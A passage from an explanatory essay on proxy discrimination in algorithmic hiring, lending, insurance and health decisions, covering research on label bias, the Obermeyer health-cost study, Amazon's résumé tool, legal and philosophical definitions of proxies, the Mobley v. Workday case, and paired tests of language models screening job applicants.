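Deleting race can even widen the gap. Gillis and Spiess give the example of credit scores. If minority borrowers more often use lenders outside the mainstream, and rating agencies give less credit for repaying such loans, a minority borrower with a score of 650 may be more reliable than a White borrower with the same score. In that case g favours the minority group, and a model that has access to race can correct for the faulty score. A model without race can make only the part of the correction that the other inputs allow. (Some methods train a model with the trait and then average it out of the predictions.)

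### Simpler models make group membership more useful

In Gillis and Spiess's simulation, race made no difference to default once everything else was known. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) prove in *Simplicity Creates Inequity* that, in such a case, a model has no use for the trait only if it uses everything that matters.

They consider applicants from an advantaged group A and a disadvantaged group D. An applicant's true quality depends on a list of features and not on the group, but better combinations of features are relatively more common in A. A *simple* model sorts applicants into cells by fixing the values of some features and ignoring the others, as a short decision tree does, and gives everyone in a cell the cell's average quality. Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that if such a model ignores group membership, adding it always raises the average quality of the people admitted and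 lowers the share who come from D. (At some admission rates the effect may be zero.)

One of their examples is a college that stops reading admission essays. Suppose that applicants with strong essays have a quality of 80 and those with weak essays 60, and that half of group A but only a quarter of group D write strong ones. If the college reads the essays, knowing an applicant's group doesn't improve its prediction of quality. Without the essays, it would predict 70 for an applicant from A and 65 for one from D, the average quality in each group. In the notation used above, dropping the essays raises g from zero to 5 points. If the college also removed group from its data but kept a neighbourhood flag like the lender's, its model would subtract 3 points from the predicted quality of flagged applicants.

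Ban-the-box laws, which prevent employers from asking job applicants about criminal records, may have had a similar result. Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite a field experiment by Agan and Starr, who found that the racial gap in callbacks grew after such laws took effect. A common interpretation is that employers who could no longer see criminal records relied more on race.

The paper's other main result is that for every simple model, some more complex one does at least as well on both quality and the share admitted from D, and better on both at some admission rate. This is easy to misread as a claim that complex models are fairer. If the two groups of college applicants are equally large and the college admits half of all applicants, four possible rules compare as follows:

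| Rule | Average quality of those admitted | Share from group D |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore essays and group, and choose at random | 67.5 | 50% |
| Ignore essays but prefer the group with the higher average | 70.0 | 0% |
| Read only group D's essays, admit the strong ones, and fill the remaining places at random | 69.3 | 57% |
| Read everyone's essays and ignore the group | 75.0 | 40% |

The third rule beats the first on both measures, as the theorem implies, but it treats the two groups differently. Reading everyone's essays gives the most accurate result but leaves group D with a smaller share than choosing at random would. So the theorem does not imply that adding information will help the disadvantaged group. It is still a reason to be careful about deleting columns, since a deleted column may have measured the real cause, and without it group membership and every proxy for group membership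 become more useful for predicting the outcome.

### Real differences and biased labels

So far, g has been a real difference in the outcome, but biased labels can produce the same g. Suppose groups A and B repay equally well, but loan officers rated members of B 10 points too low. The training data would look the same as in the original example, and a model without the trait would again reproduce 3.6 points with one flag and 9.2 with twenty.

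The two cases call for different responses. If the difference is real, adding flags brings the lender's predictions closer to the truth on average. If it comes from biased ratings, each added flag makes predictions less accurate, although tests against the same biased ratings will show an improvement. In that case, a model with no flags would correctly give both groups the same score. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) cites Zanger-Tishler and colleagues, who showed more generally that removing features can improve predictions of the true outcome when the labels are biased.

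Isley and colleagues measured how much label bias a model inherits. They took 1,112 applications to a master's programme that admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20, treated those scores as correct, and then raised men's scores and lowered women's. They converted the essays, résumés, transcripts and reference letters into *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a language model calculates from a text, and trained a linear model on them to predict the altered scores. They left out gender and other explicit demographic fields.

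To measure bias, they used a *paired test*, which gives a model two versions of one application that differ only in a chosen cue. They used language models to write a male and a female version of each application, with matching names, pronouns, titles and words such as "son" or "waitress". If the bias in the labels depends only on gender, they prove that

inherited bias = (label bias in favour of men) × (difference in how male the two versions look)

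The second factor is the average change in the probability that the applicant is a man, judged from the embeddings alone. It was 0.91, so altering the scores to favour men by 2 points would add about 1.8 points to the model's bias. A separate model predicted applicants' gender from the embeddings with an AUC of 0.996. The measured bias broadly followed the formula as the researchers increased the advantage for men. Real bias may be less regular than this artificial bias, for instance if a reviewer underrates women only in technical subjects.

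They also found some bias before altering any scores. The model rated the male version of an application 0.64 points lower on average, with a margin of error of 0.56. They suggest that the embeddings left out something that affects admission and differs between men and women, so the model used gender as a substitute. Models with a broader set of features showed almost no such bias. This is the missing admission essay problem in a real dataset, and it means a paired test can reveal bias even when the labels are fair.

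### Health costs as a measure of health need

A label can also be accurate and still measure the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial program that did not use race as an input. American health systems used it to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Its developers wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but trained it to predict the cost of a patient's care in the following year.

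Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital, which automatically selected patients with risk scores at or above the 97th percentile. At that percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. The gap arose because the scores predicted cost, and Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers point to barriers that come with poverty, such as transport and time off work, and to differences in trust and in how doctors treat Black patients.

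The program probably didn't need to rebuild race, although it is often cited as an example of proxies for race. Its inputs included detailed records of each patient's past costs, which directly measure what it was predicting. Black and White patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs. At the median score, the averages were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients, so adding race to the inputs would not obviously have lowered Black patients' scores. The program did not meet Prince and Schwarcz's condition, but it was still biased because cost was the wrong outcome to predict.

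The remedy was therefore a different label. Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the same kind of data, again without race. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted costs and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The paper's best-known result is an estimate that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. To get this figure, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. That calculation uses patients' actual health in the year the program was supposed to predict, which no developer would know in advance, so the change from 14.1% to 26.7% is a better guide to what a new label can achieve.

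*How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, an article from Chicago Booth, the business school of one of the researchers, reports that the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. A label that combined costs with chronic conditions then reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

### Amazon's résumé tool

Past human decisions are a riskier label because they contain whatever prejudice the decision-makers had. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) describes a British medical school that built a program in the 1980s to sort applications, based on its earlier admission decisions. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, as the staff apparently had before.

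The best-known recent example is the Amazon recruiting tool mentioned earlier. The Reuters report *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Jeffrey Dastin, 2018) describes it, based on interviews with five people who knew the project. From 2014, a team in Edinburgh built 500 models for different jobs and locations, using some 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. These résumés covered ten years and came mostly from men. The system marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two all-women's colleges.

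Amazon made the programs neutral to these terms, but they could still learn to use others. The system favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which are more common on male engineers' résumés. With 50,000 terms available, a model has many weak proxies for gender, so removing two or three strong ones leaves most of the information about gender in place. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017. It told Reuters that recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

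The usual explanation is that the tool learned from biased hiring decisions. Isley and colleagues offer another, which is that the résumé terms left out something relevant to the job that was correlated with gender, so gendered words took its place. Dastin does not report exactly what the models were trained to predict, so his article does not show which explanation is right. He does report that the data had other problems and that the tool often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs. A model with such poor measures of skill would have been more likely to rely on gendered words, even if the hiring decisions had been fair. In that case, better information about candidates' skills could have reduced the bias, but it would not have been enough if the hiring decisions were biased, because the model would still have gained accuracy by predicting which candidates the recruiters had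 preferred.

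## What counts as a proxy in philosophy and law

In Amazon's recruiting tool, the women's colleges and the verb "executed" are both proxies for sex under the working definition, but a court could treat them very differently. Since almost every feature carries some information about a protected trait, philosophers and lawyers have looked for narrower definitions. These definitions depend on why a feature predicts the outcome, how its link to the trait arose, or what the decision-maker intended, and they conflict even in standard examples.

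Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, a draft paper by a law professor, tests the main accounts on two hypothetical cases:

- **The insurer.** The law forbids a life insurer to use genetic information. Its model uses membership of a Facebook support group for people with a particular genetic disease.
- **The lender.** The law forbids a bank to use race. Its model, trained without data on race, uses postcodes to predict repayment, and the bank turns down a disproportionate number of Black and Latino applicants.

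| Account | A feature is a proxy for a trait if | Support group | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical, strict reading | it predicts the outcome only because it tracks the trait | Yes | No |
| Statistical, as Prince and Schwarcz word it | it predicts the outcome at least partly because it tracks the trait | Yes | Yes, if race would improve the prediction |
| Historical | past discrimination explains why it picks out the people it does | Probably not | Yes |
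| Intentional | the decision-maker chose it to reach people with the trait | No | No |
| Hellman's own view | the trait affects the decision through it, and using it expresses much the same thing as using the trait | Probably | Plausibly, but a close case |

### Why the feature predicts the outcome

Under Prince and Schwarcz's statistical account, membership of the support group is a proxy because it would probably stop predicting claims if the model also included applicants' genetic test results.

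The same comparison separates proxy discrimination from unequal effects in general. In Prince and Schwarcz's version of the case, the Facebook group campaigns for African Americans' access to genetic testing, so higher prices for members would probably fall most heavily on Black applicants. They still would not call membership a proxy for race, because it would predict claims equally well in a model that included race. (They assume that income, access to healthcare and similar variables explain any racial difference in life expectancy.)

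Hellman takes Prince and Schwarcz's account to require that a feature's predictive power come *only* from the trait, and objects that it therefore doesn't count the lender's postcode as a proxy. Postcodes also reflect wealth and income, so they would still predict repayment in a model that included race. But Prince and Schwarcz's definition says that the feature's usefulness must derive "at least in part" from its link to the protected group. They also quote the economists Pope and Sydnor, whose example of a variable that partially stands in for another is a zip code in a model without race. The looser reading therefore seems right.

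In the earlier example, the neighbourhood flag's weight fell from 6 points to zero once the model included group membership, so the flag was a proxy on both readings. If its weight had fallen only to 4 points, a third of the original weight would have come from the group, and the flag would be a proxy on Prince and Schwarcz's wording but not on Hellman's reading. If the weight had stayed at 6, the flag would not be a proxy on either reading, however well it predicted group membership.

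The looser wording handles the lender case better but makes proxies very common. Huang and Hooker, for example, found a significant change in weight at all 34 car insurers they studied. Anyone who applies this account has to decide how large a change matters.

### How the link arose

The philosopher Gabrielle Johnson, whose work Hellman discusses, instead holds that a feature is a proxy if past discrimination against a group explains why using the feature picks out the people it does. The postcode the lender uses plausibly qualifies, because discrimination helped to determine where people live. Membership of the support group probably does not, because even in a society that had never discriminated against people with a genetic disease, they and their families might want to meet others in the same situation.

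Johnson does not require the feature to correlate with the trait today. Suppose banks refused for decades to lend in a Black neighbourhood, house prices there stayed low, and the neighbourhood now has the same racial mix as the rest of the city. On this account, a lender that avoided the neighbourhood because of its low prices would seem to be using a proxy for race, even though the policy no longer fell more heavily on Black applicants. The low prices are a lasting effect of injustice, but it is unclear who the victim of racial discrimination would be. Hellman had earlier proposed, and then criticised, a version that avoids this problem by requiring both a current correlation and a history of injustice that explains it.

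### What the decision-maker intended

Under US constitutional law, whether a neutral rule discriminates depends on intent. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court considered a Massachusetts law that gave veterans a lifetime preference for state civil-service jobs. Nearly 98% of veterans were men, so the preference excluded many women. The Court held that the preference would be sex discrimination only if the legislature had adopted it because of its effect on women, and not merely in spite of it.

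The Court drew a similar line in *Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins* (1993), where an employee claimed that his employer had fired him because his pension was about to vest. As Prince and Schwarcz explain, years of service correlate with age, but the Court held that the two are not the same. The result would have been different if the employer had targeted employees with a certain pension status because it assumed they were older.

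On this account, the same postcode rule can be a proxy at one bank and not at another. In the mid-twentieth century, many American financial firms used an intentional proxy when they refused to serve Black neighbourhoods in order to avoid Black customers, a practice known as *redlining*. A model can arrive at the same rule by minimising its prediction error, without that aim. Hellman therefore concludes that machine learning would involve almost no proxies unless someone deliberately instructed the program to use them.

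The account covers the firms that most deserve blame, but it does not help an applicant whom a model rejects because of where they live. US law is also unclear about whether intention is enough. For example, legal scholars disagree about whether a university may try to admit more Black and Latino students by preferring applicants whose parents did not attend college.

### Seven elements of proxy discrimination

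Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, breaks the definitions in earlier work into seven elements, which apply to the lender as follows:

| Element | In the lender's case |
|---|---|
| Capacity | The postcode reveals race to some degree |
| Proxy use | The postcode affects the credit score |
| Target unused | The model does not use race itself |
| Bottom-line impact | Credit scores differ by race |
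| Consequential use | Using the postcode causes that difference |
| Capacity-induced use | The model uses the postcode because it reveals race |
| Substitution | The model uses the postcode because it cannot use race |

Some writers call a feature a proxy because of its capacity alone. Prince and Schwarcz's definition corresponds to capacity-induced use. An intentional definition also requires a purpose, for instance that the lender uses postcodes in order to produce the racial difference in scores.

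Defining a proxy as any feature that can predict a trait is too broad. The result of a genetic test for the sickle-cell variant correlates with race, but it would be odd to accuse someone who uses it to predict sickle-cell anaemia of using a proxy for race, because they are interested in the gene. Another approach counts a feature as a proxy only if the trait causes it, which is too narrow. An employer that wants to avoid workers with high medical costs might ask applicants whether they are willing to gather shopping carts. The question is a useful stand-in for medical costs because good health leads to both willingness and low costs, even though neither causes the other.

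Even comparing models with and without the trait can mislead. Suppose two columns are identical and each predicts the label perfectly. Ridge regression, which uses the L2 penalty described earlier, gives a column a weight of about 1 if it is the only one included, but gives each a weight of about 0.5 if both are. Each column's weight falls when the other is added, so each appears to be a proxy for the other. An auditor would need some knowledge of the subject to decide which column is the proxy.

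Tschantz concludes that no set of these elements is clearly necessary and sufficient. The term "proxy discrimination" fits better as more of them hold and as they hold more strongly. A precise definition would either be artificially narrow or rule out almost all classification, so Tschantz finds the term useful for naming a group of concerns but not, on its own, for deciding which features to ban.

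### Why the law protects the trait

Hellman agrees that several definitions of "proxy" describe how people use the word, and argues that ordinary usage cannot settle which is correct. She thinks the more important question is when the law or morality should treat using a feature as if it were using the trait itself. Someone who used a proxy for race would then have to meet the same high standard of justification as someone who used race, but not every proxy would be unlawful.

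What counts as a proxy depends on the setting. A club member who can't attend a meeting can make another member their voting proxy by signing a form, even if the two have nothing in common. That rule makes sense given the purpose of voting. Hellman argues that we must settle two disputed questions before we can say what counts as a proxy in discrimination.

One question is what counts as discrimination. Suppose an employer sincerely rejects race as a reason for hiring but unconsciously rates a Black applicant's qualifications lower because he is Black. The employer has discriminated by race on the "causes" view, which defines discrimination as worse treatment caused by a trait, but not on the "reasons" view, which requires him to have taken the trait as his reason. The "reasons" view rules out every account of proxies except the intentional one, because a model has no reasons of its own (unless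 some of its processes are enough like acting for a reason). The "causes" view is compatible with all three accounts.

The other question is why some traits are protected at all. Hellman's own answer is that treating people differently by race or sex is more likely to demean them than treating them differently by, say, the first letter of their surname. Combined with the causes view, this means a feature is a proxy for a trait if the trait affects the decision through that feature and using the feature expresses much the same thing as using the trait. Rejecting graduates of Wellesley, a well-known women's college, expresses much the same thing as rejecting women, so a Wellesley degree is a proxy for sex. Postcodes are less clear-cut, but they are a plausible proxy for race because people associate refusing loans by area with the history of redlining. A preference for applicants whose parents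 did not attend college is not a proxy for race on this view, even if a university adopts it to increase racial diversity.

Hellman does not apply her view to the insurer. Under that view, membership in a disease support group would probably count as a proxy, because charging members more seems to express much the same thing as charging people with the disease gene more. But the reason for protecting genetic information may have little to do with insult. Prince and Schwarcz list other aims of such laws, including spreading the cost of bad luck and keeping people from being afraid to take useful tests. Charging support group members more defeats these aims whatever it expresses. Prince and Schwarcz argue more generally that laws against using predictive traits exist mainly to prevent certain outcomes, so a proxy that produces the same outcomes defeats the laws' purpose.

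Hellman's view also has trouble with the proxies that learned models are most likely to use. A weighted combination of 100 columns has no social meaning, and perhaps nobody outside the company knows it exists. If protection depends on what a decision expresses, such a model could rebuild race almost perfectly without counting as using a proxy. Alexander and Cole, two legal scholars whom Tschantz discusses, come close to accepting this. They think one reason to ban accurate discrimination is that its open use reinforces negative attitudes, which hidden proxies do not do. But they admit they are uncomfortable with a rule that rewards ignorance, since a decision-maker who learns why a hidden proxy works is in much the same moral position as one who chose it knowingly.

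The outcome-based aim that Prince and Schwarcz describe fits insurance and lending better than Hellman's, because the main harm to a rejected borrower is the lost loan. This difference suggests that no single definition will suit every law, since a statute meant to prevent insults needs a different account of proxies from one meant to keep insurance affordable.

### Direct discrimination in the EU and the UK

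European courts have had to decide when a feature is close enough to a trait to count as the trait, and they have not required intention. The classification matters because a decision-maker can defend indirect discrimination as a proportionate way of reaching a legitimate aim, but generally has no such defence for direct discrimination. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, propose a two-step test for showing that a model discriminates directly:

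1. **Proxy capacity.** The model contains a criterion, or a combination of criteria, with an "inextricable link" to a protected trait.
2. **Proxy use.** The model applies that criterion, and someone receives less favourable treatment as a result.

Pregnancy is the standard example of a criterion inextricably linked to a trait, in this case sex. UK judges look for an "exact correspondence", which means that everyone the criterion disadvantages must have the trait, although some people with the trait may be unaffected. In *James v Eastleigh*, a swimming pool gave free entry to people who had reached the state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. Men aged 60 to 64 therefore had to pay, while women of the same age did not. The rule discriminated directly by sex because it disadvantaged only men, even though it made no difference to most of them.

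The Court of Justice of the EU has been less strict. In *WABE*, it held that an employer's ban on all visible political, philosophical or religious signs was not direct discrimination, since anyone may have a religion or belief. A ban on only large, conspicuous signs could be direct discrimination, because some religions require headscarves or similar items. A person might also wear a large sign for political reasons, so wearing one does not correspond exactly to following such a religion. In *Jyske Finans*, however, the court refused to treat country of birth as a proxy for ethnic origin, because people from one country can belong to many ethnic groups.

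Weerts and colleagues explain most of these decisions by asking whether the criterion would have applied to the person "but for" the trait. A man of 62, for example, would have reached pension age but for his sex. They suggest that direct discrimination requires such a deterministic link, while a statistical link is enough for indirect discrimination. They warn that the courts have been inconsistent and have not treated this question as the whole test. A model that passes it may therefore still discriminate directly in some other way.

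For the second step, the criterion must significantly influence the outcome, though it does not have to be the only or main cause. Being part of the background is not enough. In *B v A*, a manager dismissed an employee after their romantic relationship ended. She argued that the dismissal would not have happened but for her sex, but the tribunal found that the reason was the breakdown of the relationship.

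The lender's postcode would probably fail the first step, because people from several ethnic groups usually live in the same area. The postcode rule would then normally fall under indirect discrimination, and the lender could try to justify it by its accuracy. The two women's colleges in the Amazon example would come much closer to passing, because marking down their graduates disadvantages almost only women. The verb "executed" would fail, since many women use it and many men do not.

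It is harder to decide whether a combination of features counts as a proxy. Weerts and colleagues imagine a boys' school that started to admit girls in a certain year. Neither attendance nor age alone reveals a person's sex, but everyone who attended the school and is above a certain age is a man. It is still unclear how complex a combination the courts will consider. A model that combines thousands of features can predict sex very accurately but still make some mistakes, so it might never meet a test that requires an exact match. The strict rule would then apply to obvious proxies, which a developer can easily delete, while the hidden proxies that replace them would fall under the more lenient rule.

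The EU's AI Act of 2024 leaves these definitions in place. It classifies AI systems used for recruitment, credit scoring, and life and health insurance pricing as high-risk, and requires their developers to check training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. Under the Act as adopted, most of these duties start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them for these uses until December 2027 at the latest.

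### Treatment and impact in the United States

In US law, a decision-maker commits disparate treatment by using a protected trait openly or by intentionally discriminating through a proxy. A proxy that a model finds without anyone's intending it generally falls under disparate impact, which involves a series of steps:

1. The person suing shows that a neutral practice harms a protected group disproportionately.
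2. The employer or other defendant shows that the practice serves a legitimate purpose rooted in business necessity.
3. The defendant can still lose if a less discriminatory practice would have served that purpose.

The second step does little to stop proxies. The lender can point out that postcodes predict repayment, which is why the model uses them, and Prince and Schwarcz expect most firms to succeed with this argument. The legal scholars Grimmelmann and Westreich would require an employer to show that its model's scores explain job performance and do not merely correlate with it. That would help someone challenging a proxy, because a feature that predicts performance only by revealing race does not explain it.

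Federal law recognises disparate impact in employment and housing, but state insurance law generally does not. The federal ban on genetic discrimination covers health insurers and employers, while the rules for life insurers vary by state. A life insurer whose model learned by itself to use the support group as a predictor might therefore face no claim at all, although the statistical account handles this case best.

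The federal government has moved further towards the intentional account. In April 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and directed agencies to give its enforcement low priority. Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* mentions the order as one reason for a "fractured legal landscape". In December 2025, the Justice Department withdrew its own disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money. Workers can still sue for disparate impact, however, because Congress wrote it into federal employment law in 1991 and an executive order can't repeal a statute.

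Intentional proxies have received more attention over the same period. Hellman quotes a July 2025 memorandum in which Attorney General Pam Bondi advised recipients of federal money that neutral criteria can be unlawful proxies. According to the memorandum, criteria such as "lived experience" and geographic targeting break federal law if an organisation designs or applies them intending to advantage or disadvantage people by a protected trait. Under this guidance, a university that favours certain regions to increase racial diversity would be at risk, but a bank whose model had learned to use postcodes on its own would not.

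Some states have gone the other way and written proxies into rules that do not depend on intention alone:

- An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, in force since January 2026, forbids employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect in decisions such as hiring. It also forbids them to use zip codes as a proxy for protected classes.
- California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, define a proxy as a characteristic or category closely correlated with a protected trait. They prohibit selection criteria, including proxies, that discriminate.
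- A Colorado insurance law of 2021 covers models that use outside data such as social-media habits and location. It counts their use as unfair discrimination if the data correlate with a trait such as race and produce a worse outcome for the group than the underlying insurance risk can reasonably explain.

California's definition of a proxy matches what Tschantz calls capacity, so it covers a feature whether or not a model uses it because of its link to the protected trait. The separate ban on discriminatory criteria determines which uses are unlawful. Colorado's law comes closer to measuring how much of a group's higher price is due to real risk. Illinois's law names zip codes but leaves open what it means to use them "as a proxy". An employer that uses zip codes to estimate commuting time would comply under an intentional reading, but perhaps not under a statistical one if commuting time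 predicts job tenure partly because it is correlated with race.

### Mobley v. Workday

A California lawsuit has begun to test how US law applies to proxies in hiring software. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated against him and other applicants based on race, age and disability. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, filed a brief supporting his claims, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026).

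Most of the rulings so far concern motions to dismiss. Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that the judge ruling on such a motion decides whether the plaintiff has a legal claim, assuming everything in the complaint is true. A judge who lets a claim continue has therefore not found that the software discriminates.

Workday does not employ the people it screens, so an early dispute was whether employment law covers it. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the original complaint but allowed Mobley to amend it. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing suggested that it recruited candidates. The court accepted that Workday could be an agent of the employers, since they had plausibly delegated to it their traditional task of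 rejecting and advancing applicants.

In May 2025, Lin allowed Mobley to represent other applicants aged 40 or over on the age claim, if they choose to join. Her reason, quoted in People of Color in Tech (2026), was that they were all "allegedly required to compete on unequal footing" because of Workday's recommendations. The ruling was preliminary and decided only that the applicants' claims were similar enough to proceed together.

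In March 2026, Lin rejected Workday's argument that the federal law on age discrimination does not protect job applicants. HR Dive reports that she also dismissed some California claims and one plaintiff's disability claim, but gave the plaintiffs until 27 March to correct them.

The revised disability claim concerns proxies most directly. The plaintiffs allege that the software can screen people out through "proxy indicators" of disability and illness, such as gaps in employment history. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that on 22 June 2026 Lin refused to dismiss this claim. She also allowed the California claims to go ahead, including those of people outside the state, because Workday had allegedly taken part in unlawful conduct from its California headquarters. She dismissed a claim of discrimination against Asian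 Americans because the plaintiffs had not followed the right procedure to add it.

None of these rulings establishes that Workday's software uses employment gaps or that it treats any group worse. Workday denies the allegations. It says that its tools do not make hiring decisions and that they use only job qualifications, not protected traits such as race, age or disability. This would be a good answer to a claim that the software uses disability itself, but not to the proxy claim, because an employer can regard an unbroken work history as a qualification.

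The accounts of proxies would require different evidence about those gaps. On the statistical account, the plaintiffs would have to show that gaps predict the outcome partly because they track illness, and not only because skills fade when people are out of work. On the intentional account, they would have to show that someone chose gaps in order to exclude disabled people. A disparate-impact claim could succeed if penalising gaps disproportionately excludes disabled applicants and Workday or the employers cannot justify the practice.

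The plaintiffs will have to get much of this evidence without Workday's own bias tests, because a magistrate judge refused on 29 May 2026 to make the company hand over its test data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it.

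## Language models deciding on job and loan applications

A general-purpose language model can screen job applicants or assess borrowers without training on an employer's past hires or a lender's past loans. Its associations with a name, a college or a neighbourhood come from its training text and from *post-training*, the later stage in which developers shape how it responds. Changing only one of these cues changes some of its decisions, but not always in the same direction. In most of the recent hiring tests, Black and female candidates had a small or moderate advantage, but three of the four models in a mortgage test rejected more applications from minority neighbourhoods.

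### The paired test

Economists have long used the paired test on human employers, often by changing only the applicant's name. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, adapted it to language models. They wrote 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles for about 6,000 real American job postings. The two profiles in a pair had the same education and work history, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. They asked each model whether to invite each candidate to a phone interview.

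The model may accept both versions, reject both, or accept only one. Write b for the number of pairs in which only the White candidate succeeds, c for the number in which only the Black candidate does, and n for the number of all pairs. The gap in acceptance rates is (b − c)/n, because pairs with the same decision for both candidates cancel out. *McNemar's test* checks whether chance could explain the difference between b and c. If the names had no effect on average, each split decision would be equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a coin. The test statistic is

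(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

and chance alone would push it above 3.84 only about 5% of the time.

GPT-3.5, the oldest model in the study, accepted only the White candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443. The gap is 510/24,024, or 2.1 percentage points, and the test statistic is about 186, so chance is an implausible explanation. Gao and colleagues cite a field experiment at 108 large American firms in which White-sounding names had a 1.6-point advantage.

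A small test can miss a gap of this size. In a test with 222 pairs, a gap of 2.1 points would be about five split decisions. Even if all five favoured the White candidate, the test statistic would be only 3.2.

The gap can also understate how often the name changes the decision. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, made split decisions in 3,643 pairs (15%), but most of them cancelled out, leaving a gap of 3.0 points in favour of Black candidates. Some of these splits may not reflect race, since swapping one White name for another might also change some decisions.

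### Realistic hiring prompts

Earlier paired tests had suggested that a sentence telling the model not to discriminate removed nearly all bias. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether this still worked in more realistic prompts. They took 110 to 120 real IT résumés, added names and pronouns suggesting a Black or White man or woman, and asked eight models whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions.

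The short prompt had no company details. The realistic prompt added the company's name, the job's location in some cases, and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. Another version also told the model to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10%. The table gives the average gap in favour of Black candidates across the four instructions, in percentage points:

| Model | Short prompt, yes or no | With Meta's details, yes or no | With Meta's details, brief reasoning first | The same, with the top-10% rule |
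|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Sonnet 4, then 3.5 Sonnet for the reasoning columns) | 1.1 | 8.9 | 2.4 | 7.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 | 0.1 | 7.3 |
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 6.6 | 3.8 | 4.6 |

The four open models varied more. With Meta's details, the gap grew from about 2 points to almost 12 for Mistral Small 24B but reached only about 2 for Gemma 2 27B. Gender gaps were usually smaller and favoured women. GPT-4o was an exception to the good results with short prompts. It already favoured women by about 4 points with those prompts, and by about 8 with the top-10% rule.

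The gaps in favour of Black and female candidates were much the same after Karvonen and Marks deleted the passages about diversity from Meta's description of its culture, so those passages alone don't explain the gaps. The gaps also appeared with details from General Motors and Palantir.

Part of the explanation may be that the realistic prompts made the models more selective. Mistral Small accepted 87% of candidates with the short prompt and 40% with Meta's details, and a cue can change a decision only if the candidate is close to the cutoff. But selectivity can't fully explain the results, because Claude Sonnet 4 had a gap of half a point when it accepted 79% of candidates with the short prompt under one instruction, and a gap of 7.5 points when it accepted 82% with Meta's details under another.

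Asking for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer nearly removed Gemini's gap, but the gap returned with the top-10% rule. (The written explanations never mentioned race or gender.)

Karvonen and Marks also tested whether a college could have the same effect as a name. They removed the names and added one line to each résumé identifying the candidate as an active member of a college's alumni network for technology. The colleges were Howard in Washington and Morehouse in Atlanta, which are historically Black, and Georgetown and Emory, in the same two cities, which have mainly White students. All four open models favoured the candidates from Howard and Morehouse, by about 7.6 points for Gemma 3 12B and Mistral Small and about 2.5 for the other two.

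A college can signal things other than race, such as prestige, but editing race-related activity inside the models sharply reduced the gap, which is the best evidence that race played a part. An employer that deleted names from résumés would therefore still have a problem. Amazon had a similar problem with the names of women's colleges, although in the language models' decisions the college helps the group it identifies.

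### Newer models

Gao and colleagues used a short prompt to test 14 models released between 2023 and 2026. Only GPT-3.5 favoured White candidates. Nine later models favoured Black candidates by 0.4 to 3.0 points, though two of those gaps are not statistically significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The other four had no detectable gap. The results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.9 points, and most later models favoured women, by up to 5.8 points (Claude 3 Haiku).

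They suggest that post-training first reversed the bias in the original text and then, as methods improved, moved closer to neutrality. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no detectable gap on race or gender. This explanation is plausible for OpenAI's models, but it depends on a single model from 2023, and the study did not compare models before and after post-training. The GPT-5.4-mini result also comes from the kind of short prompt on which GPT-4o looked almost unbiased on race in Karvonen and Marks's test.

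None of these tests covers the strongest models of late 2026. In the summary of the *Claude Fable 5* system card, the safety report released with the model in June 2026, Anthropic states that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 perform similarly to earlier models on prompts about "bias and integrity". It makes the same general comparison for Claude Sonnet 5. These statements don't include acceptance rates for matched applicants, so they don't show whether the gaps in hiring decisions have disappeared.

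### Hiring, pay and the wording of the advert

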